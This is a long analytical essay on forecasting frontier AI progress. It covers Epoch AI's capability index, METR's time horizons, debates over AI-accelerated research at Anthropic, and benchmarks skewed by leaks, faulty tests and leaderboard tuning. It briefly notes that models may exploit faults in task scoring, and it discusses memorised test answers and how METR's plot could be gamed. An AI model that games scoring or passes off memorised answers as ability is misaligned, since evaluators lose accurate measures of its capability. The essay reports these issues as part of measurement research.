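Removing a single model can change Fable 5's lead from two months to nearly six, or to less than two weeks, depending on the model. The first and last points have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line. GPT-5 Pro, the last point, qualified as a record-setter by only 0.29 points, although the 90% interval for its score is more than three points wide.

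### Measuring tasks by human time

The ECI estimates a test's difficulty from AI models' scores. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) instead rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, after finding that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. A time horizon of two hours gives at least a rough idea of the work involved, which an ECI score of 160 doesn't do by itself.

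METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

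An AI model then attempts each task six times, using tools such as a program that runs its code. METR's staff check suspicious successes in case the model has exploited a fault in the scoring. They then fit a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. log₂(h ÷ t) is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach h, and β sets how fast the success rate falls each time the length doubles. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

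A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 should complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, is about 24 minutes.

The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, fitted to short and long tasks together. METR (2026) warns that progress on long tasks can lower it. Suppose a newer model still completes 77% of half-hour tasks but now completes 40% of eight-hour ones. Its 50% horizon doubles to four hours and β falls to 0.4. The flatter curve crosses 80% at about 22 minutes, so the 80% horizon gets slightly shorter even though the model has improved.

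A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time the model spends working. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% figure is an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

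METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight trend line. Because the scale is logarithmic, a constant slope means that the horizon doubles at a fixed interval, called the doubling time.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements. It expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the doubling time changed for trends with different starting dates.

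| Start of trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused the original results for the oldest models. The revised trend is faster from 2023 onwards because early models did worse on the new tasks and recent ones did better. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

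The starting date affects the forecast even more than the revision does. The same organisation's revised figures give a different doubling time for each starting date. The revised horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is 320 minutes, or a little over five hours. If the horizon doubled every 196 days from there, the frontier would reach about 19 hours a year later. It would reach 37 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and more than 90 hours with one of 89 days.

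METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. By then METR put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half its original estimate of seven months. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, rather than a little over threefold.

Other data support fast exponential growth, though at different rates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of unusual machine-learning tasks and found that time horizons doubled about every five months for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. That study used language models to estimate how long the tasks would take people, so its horizons are less reliable than METR's.

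METR's human times have weaknesses too. The original method ignores contractors who failed a task, and it treats a time based on one or two attempts as no less reliable than one based on many. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and carried these uncertainties through to the final results.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual contractors typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

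Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because multiplying every task length by the same number raises the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the latest rate, a forecast of when models reach a particular horizon would be off by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its best contractors to the hardest tasks. If it had, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR's times. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models and overestimated the doubling time.

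### Tasks that need judgement

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on such tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. Epoch AI likewise found that progress sped up after the first reasoning models, mainly on measures of programming and mathematics.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers graded. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

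There were still signs of progress. A year earlier, models' test designs had been "clearly below the bar". METR now rated those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. So a forecaster should not apply the 3.6-month doubling time to work of this kind, or assume that any benchmark trend carries over to everyday jobs.

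### Choices that change a forecast

**Record-setters or all releases.** Epoch AI fits its line only to models that set a record on release, which suits a forecast of the best available model. The table also contains many small, cheap models. In August 2025, the six new models in it averaged 143.2, nearly seven points below GPT-5, the best of them. The five from the first half of August 2026 averaged 156.0, between six and seven points below Fable 5. A line fitted to all releases would therefore have risen at a similar rate but predicted any given score about six months too late.

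A line through record-setters doesn't reflect a pause in progress until someone sets the next record. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, no model in the table had beaten Fable 5's score from June. The line had risen to about 165.2 by then, while the best score was still 162.5. Record-setters' scores are also more likely than other models' to be too high, because a small measurement error can turn a near miss into a record.

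METR and Epoch AI both date each model by its release, which is sensible for an outsider who wants to know when the public will get a certain level of ability. Dating every model three months earlier would shift the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but the slope depends on whether developers hold newer models back for more or less time than older ones.

**Revised scales.** An old forecast has to be compared with a result on the same scale. Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that a model would reach a 200-minute horizon by the end of August. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's original tasks and 214 minutes on the revised ones, so the prediction would be wrong on the old scale but right on the new one. The ECI has a milder version of this problem, because adding a benchmark can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

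Even in January 2026, METR's revised test had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so this one measurement could hardly show whether the model was ahead of the trend.

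Only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's revised test had times measured from people, and METR estimated the rest. With so few informative tasks, small technical decisions affect the results more. METR (2026) found a mistake in how it had kept its fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR published an estimate above 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added a warning that estimates in that range were unreliable.

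Extrapolating with a constant doubling time means assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is equally hard for AI, which may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

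This may explain some of the fast growth since 2024. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about 57 minutes. Most of that increase was within the easy range. The same explanation cannot account for the later increase from one hour to 12, which took about a year.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the revised data. All four matched past scores about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The existing scores can't settle which curve to use, and the choice matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

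## Telling one exceptional model from a faster trend

When several curves fit past scores equally well, a forecaster can compare how well they predict later scores. This matters most after a model scores far above the trend, which could be a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. Both explanations fit that model's score, so the forecaster needs scores from later models to distinguish them.

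Suppose a trend rises 12 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above it. If this was a one-off jump and the old pace resumes, the best model six months later should still be about 6 points above the old line. If the pace has doubled, the lead should grow to about 12 points. Smaller changes of pace take longer to detect. A 30% faster pace would add only 1.8 points to the lead in six months, which is less than the usual uncertainty in one model's score.

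### The break of 2024

The clearest past change of pace came with reasoning models. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the WeirdML machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest. One option used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others.

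The researchers first fitted each curve to the models released before an early cut-off, which was June 2024 for the ECI. They used the curve to predict later scores and recorded the errors. Then they added the next model to the data, refitted the curve and made new predictions, repeating this through the whole record. Statisticians call this an expanding-window test. It suits forecasting because it judges a curve only on scores that were not used to fit it, so a flexible curve gains nothing just by matching past scores closely.

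The main result was each curve's error on models released in the following six months. Epoch AI squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, so that large misses count for more. A curve that misses three models by 1, 3 and 5 points has an error of 3.4 by this method, compared with a plain average of 3.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of straight lines performed best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the change was both a one-off jump and a faster trend. The finding held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also held when Epoch AI converted the data to daily values, which stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

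The test was less decisive about the exact shape of the trend, because on each measure several steadily accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. The evidence therefore rules out a constant pace since 2023 much more firmly than it establishes how fast progress is now. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with single models left out, to see whether the ranking of the curves would change.

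The pair of lines also relies on hindsight, because no forecaster in early 2024 knew that reasoning models would be a separate group. The cause of the difference between the lines is uncertain too. Developers began to use more computing power for each answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

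An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a change in each trend's growth rate without sorting the models into types. It found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and that the time horizon's rose by 40% in October 2024. Fitted dates like these can easily be off by several months, so they are a poor guide to which model or method caused the change.

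WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on work under such limits, which may be why reasoning models brought no visible acceleration. But WeirdML's scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which could easily be too short a period to reveal a real acceleration.

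### One model and five estimates

Claude Mythos Preview was the next candidate for a break in the trend. Estimates of its lead published between April and June 2026 ranged from less than one month to more than six.

| Source | What it measured | Trend used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General ability | Anthropic's own earlier models | 5 to 7 months ahead |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability | Best models from all developers | 1 to 2 months ahead |
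| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity, on tests available in May | Best models from all developers | 0.75 months ahead |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, mostly writing exploits | Trend since early 2025 | 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13) |
| AISI | Length of cybersecurity tasks | Best models since late 2024 | Well ahead, by an uncertain amount |

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, which combines a different set of benchmarks, and expressed the jump as a change of pace. Anthropic's progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 4.3 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

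The two figures differ so much because they spread the same jump over different periods. When a single model is ahead of the trend, a rough formula is:

change of pace = (months since the assumed break + months ahead of the old trend) ÷ months since the assumed break

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. The closer the assumed start of a faster trend is to the model's announcement, the larger the acceleration appears. If the new trend began two months before the announcement, Anthropic made seven months of progress in two, or 3.5 times the old pace. If it began four and a half months before, the ratio is only 2.1. Anthropic's fitted lines gave somewhat different values but have the same weakness.

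Mythos Preview's lead is smaller when it is compared with models from every developer, since Anthropic was partly catching up. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's ECI score from public results. The first estimate was 160.35, which put the model about one month ahead of the field, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rose to 161.5, or two months ahead, after adding some benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out and replacing the programming test SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a separate, higher-quality test.

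Even this small lead depends on the choice of date. The analysis dated the other models by general release, but had to use the announcement date for Mythos Preview because the public had no access to it. Claude Fable 5, which has similar general ability, became publicly available nine weeks later. Dating Mythos Preview to that release would cut its lead by about two months, leaving it roughly on trend.

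The disagreement on cybersecurity has more to do with the tests. The strongest evidence in *How good is Mythos?* against a large jump was that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The analysis treated CyberGym as a test on which models could still improve. Epoch AI suspected that it was essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that a model must crash the program through one particular flaw. If any flaw counts, frontier models can cause a crash more than 95% of the time.

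*How good is Mythos?* also combined the tests by taking the median lead, which is barely affected by a few very large leads. For example, if a model is 0, 0.5, 1, 6 and 8 months ahead on five tests, its median lead is one month and its average lead is 3.1 months. Much of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI reported came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a test of flaws in financial programs that run on a blockchain. If most of the other tests are too easy, the median gives little weight to the tests that can still show a difference.

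AISI tracks the pace of progress in cybersecurity using models' 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold.

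The February trend didn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. Two models from different companies are better evidence of a change than one, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also could not measure the size of the break well. Its test suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Because Mythos Preview never failed these tasks, the results could not show how much longer a task it could complete, so AISI's margins of error were very wide at the top of the range.

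### What later results settled

By June 2026, harder tests had confirmed that the final version of Mythos Preview was much better than earlier public models at writing exploits, as the Firefox results had suggested.

The evidence on finding flaws remained ambiguous. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded each month by 21 organisations in Anthropic's programme to secure important software with Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before.

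A better comparison came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is only one program, but the result suggests that earlier models could have found many of the flaws behind the spike if someone had paid for the search.

The first new evidence on general ability came from Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored about one point above Anthropic's old trend line, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview and set no record, so its score shows only that the jump had not extended to Anthropic's other models. Nine days was also far too short for research help from Mythos Preview to affect Opus 4.7.

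Fable 5, in June, was only about two months ahead of a line fitted to reasoning models up to October 2025, so an observer looking only at public models could reasonably have called Mythos Preview a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this as a valid reading of the public data but points out that it no longer holds once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

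A jump and a faster trend could both have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fitted several trend lines to Anthropic's scores. A jump at Mythos Preview alone did not fit the later models, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit them quite well. If that is right, METR's single bent line attributes part of a one-off improvement to the faster trend. There are too few models to choose confidently between this explanation and METR's.

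### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic made the scores of those unreleased models public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

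The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the scatter of scores around one pair of trend lines. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also saw evidence that it considered more informative but could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of this evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. Outsiders must therefore rely partly on METR's judgement, and METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations.

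The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a third explanation in November 2026, on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The ECI record began rising faster in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's models began improving faster, and OpenAI then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI. Each company had therefore sped up once, and neither was improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year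 later than OpenAI did.

A combined trend can change when a different company takes the lead, even if no company changes its own pace. For example, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

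nostalgebraist's explanation fits the late-2025 bend well, and METR agrees that factors other than AI help probably contributed then. The disagreement is about what has happened since. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain it. If Anthropic is merely enjoying a delayed benefit from reasoning models, its new pace should hold steady. If its models are increasingly speeding up its research, the pace should keep rising.

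The public evidence has shifted toward a faster trend, but not yet by enough to settle the argument. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 174. The trend line for earlier reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record-holder at 169, had been about three months ahead in early September.

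The record rose 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate. But a rate calculated from two scores is sensitive to an error in either, and the period ends on an unusually strong release. Epoch AI noted that the result might be connected with AI's contribution to research, but called it "just one data point".

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

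On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus an unreleased one, all measured on the same text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

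The change is especially surprising because, under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. A sustained fall of this size therefore requires much faster growth in computing power, better methods, or a fix for something that had been holding OpenAI back.

There is a good case that the steep fall was mostly OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman had described Spud, its new base model of March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power it had not been able to use before. If so, the fall would slow when the backlog of improvements ran out.

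The longer record is consistent with a backlog. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is about three times that. The sevenfold figure is so large partly because the comparison period includes a long stall.

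Catching up could still involve AI help, since models may have worked through the backlog faster than people could have. gw treats the ordinary explanation as the default, which seems fair given the shape of this graph. The unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, had an even lower loss. That single point suggests that the backlog had not yet run out, but only a longer series could show that the new pace is lasting.

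The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden progress around 2024 and made the old rate look too slow. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small.

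A capability jump may not show up in pretraining loss, even when the loss is recorded accurately, because pretraining is only the first stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss alone would have shown almost no progress in the period when the ECI began to rise faster.

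In 2026 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss showed a break that did not appear in the ECI or a similar index from METR. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's suggested explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model with better pretraining could then score no higher than expected if it gains less from those extra tokens. METR offered this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

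Anthropic published loss data for its models on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. The next model to set a public record may therefore already exist inside the company.

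### When models help to build their successors

Most extrapolations assume that the drivers of past progress will keep growing in much the same way. Until recently, those drivers were computing budgets and human research. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, each model can affect how soon the next one arrives. Scores from before AI contributed much to research are of little use in estimating how strong this effect will be.

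Suppose progress starts at 14 points a year, and every gain of 14 points makes research 50% faster. The first 14 points take 12 months, the next 14 take eight, and the 14 after that take a little over five. The total after about 25 months is 42 points, compared with about 30 at a constant 14 points a year. The accelerating and constant-rate forecasts are identical for the first year, so a forecaster who tested them only on that year's models would have no reason to prefer the accelerating one.

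It is hard to tell how much AI help speeds up model progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Model progress need not speed up by the same factor, because the extra code may add little and experiments still need computing power and time.

Estimates of how much higher staff productivity speeds up overall progress differ widely. In spring 2026, Anthropic thought it would take roughly a 40-fold increase in its staff's productivity to double its overall pace of progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold increase would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. A survey of how much faster employees feel they work can therefore support very different conclusions about the trend, depending on which estimate is used.

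METR avoids some of this difficulty by starting with the improvement in the models and then looking for causes. Computing power is the main rival explanation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. This makes a sudden increase in the size of training runs a less likely cause. The figures don't cover the computing power Anthropic spent on experiments, which could also have sped up its research.

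Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot check which limits METR considered. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. It relies on a change of pace that METR could only estimate as a factor between about 1.3 and 3, and it assumes that the same process will keep repeating.

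Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra explains, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the company can reach the threshold before its released models show a doubling.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

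The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a sharp threshold makes the evidence seem more decisive than it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

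Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to declare the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast, made by a company with access to unreleased models and training results that outsiders cannot see.

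## Claims, demonstrations and scores that mislead

METR could check Anthropic's account of its own acceleration against internal data. Most claims about AI reach the public with much less scrutiny, and several famous ones turned out to be wrong. Some made a model look closer to a new ability than it was, while others made real progress look like failure.

### Faulty and leaked tests

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI models' programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and a program runs hidden tests on the model's solution.

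OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 cases, the hidden tests enforced details that the description did not specify. One test required a particular function name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

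The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole test, which suggests a ceiling of about 83.6% for a model that has not seen the answers. The real ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, or somewhat higher, because a model may guess what the hidden tests require.

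The answers had also leaked into training data. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers can easily include them by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. One required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned, but the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the test. All three reproduced details of real solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a problem's identification code.

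Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend on this test. A model with that score fails about 30 problems, so even if all 30 were faulty, it must have passed about 50 of the 82 faulty problems. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as a strong sign of memorisation. However, Anthropic used another AI model to estimate how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised each solution, and concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for Mythos Preview's improvement.

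An imperfect detector of memorised problems can't settle whether a new model's gain comes from memorisation. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 problems, and a new one solves the same 50 plus 40 that it has memorised. If the detector finds only half of the memorised problems and the tester removes those 20, 80 problems remain. The old model scores 63% on these and the new model 88%. The new model still looks much better, although its whole gain comes from memorisation. The critic K. Matthew Dupree made the same objection with a simulation.

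Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the 93.9% score, but Mythos Preview may still have been better at programming, since its results on exploits came from other tests. The faults in SWE-bench Verified had also hidden earlier progress. Scores barely moved for nearly a year while models became much more useful to programmers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, while AI agents under human supervision counted 200.

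Some of these faults help models, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If the other broken tasks reject good solutions, the highest achievable score is about 75%, and the best score is above that. This also makes Mythos Preview's three-month lead on SWE-bench Pro less certain.

Tests outside programming also have faults. *How good is Mythos?* cites a report that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions on Humanity's Last Exam have answers that conflict with published research. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a service that reviews benchmarks. Of the first eight it reported on, one was graded "Verified", three were graded "Flawed", and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Eight reviews are too few to show how common faults are.

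One way to check for memorisation is to give a model a new version of a test. Epoch AI had models play the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. It won 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on memory of the old game should have done much worse on the sequel.

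### Tuning to a leaderboard

A developer can raise a model's score without seeing the test answers if it knows what the scoring rewards. On the website LMArena, users ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those for chess players. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place.

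The rating belonged to a version that Meta had customised for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta had labelled it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer. When LMArena tested the version that anyone could download, it came 32nd.

Researchers from Cohere and several universities later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Publishing the best score from many versions inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 such versions each get a rating with a typical random error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

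Users preferred the experimental version's answers, and its rating fairly measured that preference. But the rating was poor evidence about the model Meta had released, and about abilities, such as programming, that a short conversation hardly tests.

Time horizons may have a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection with public descriptions. The original test had only 14 tasks that take people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and many of the tasks that may be among them are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could pay for training examples that resemble these tasks. Three more successes out of 14 would raise the success rate in that range by 21 percentage points. This isn't evidence that any developer tuned a model to the test, and METR has since added more tasks.

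### Edited demonstrations and old answers

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its first Gemini models with a six-minute video. In it, a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures while Gemini seems to watch and immediately reply aloud, but Google had given the model still images and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from three hand gestures. The prompt contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that they were part of a game.

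Google said that the prompts and answers were real but shortened, and it disclosed in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays. It also showed how it had made the video in a separate post for developers. These disclosures were accurate, but most viewers would not have seen them.

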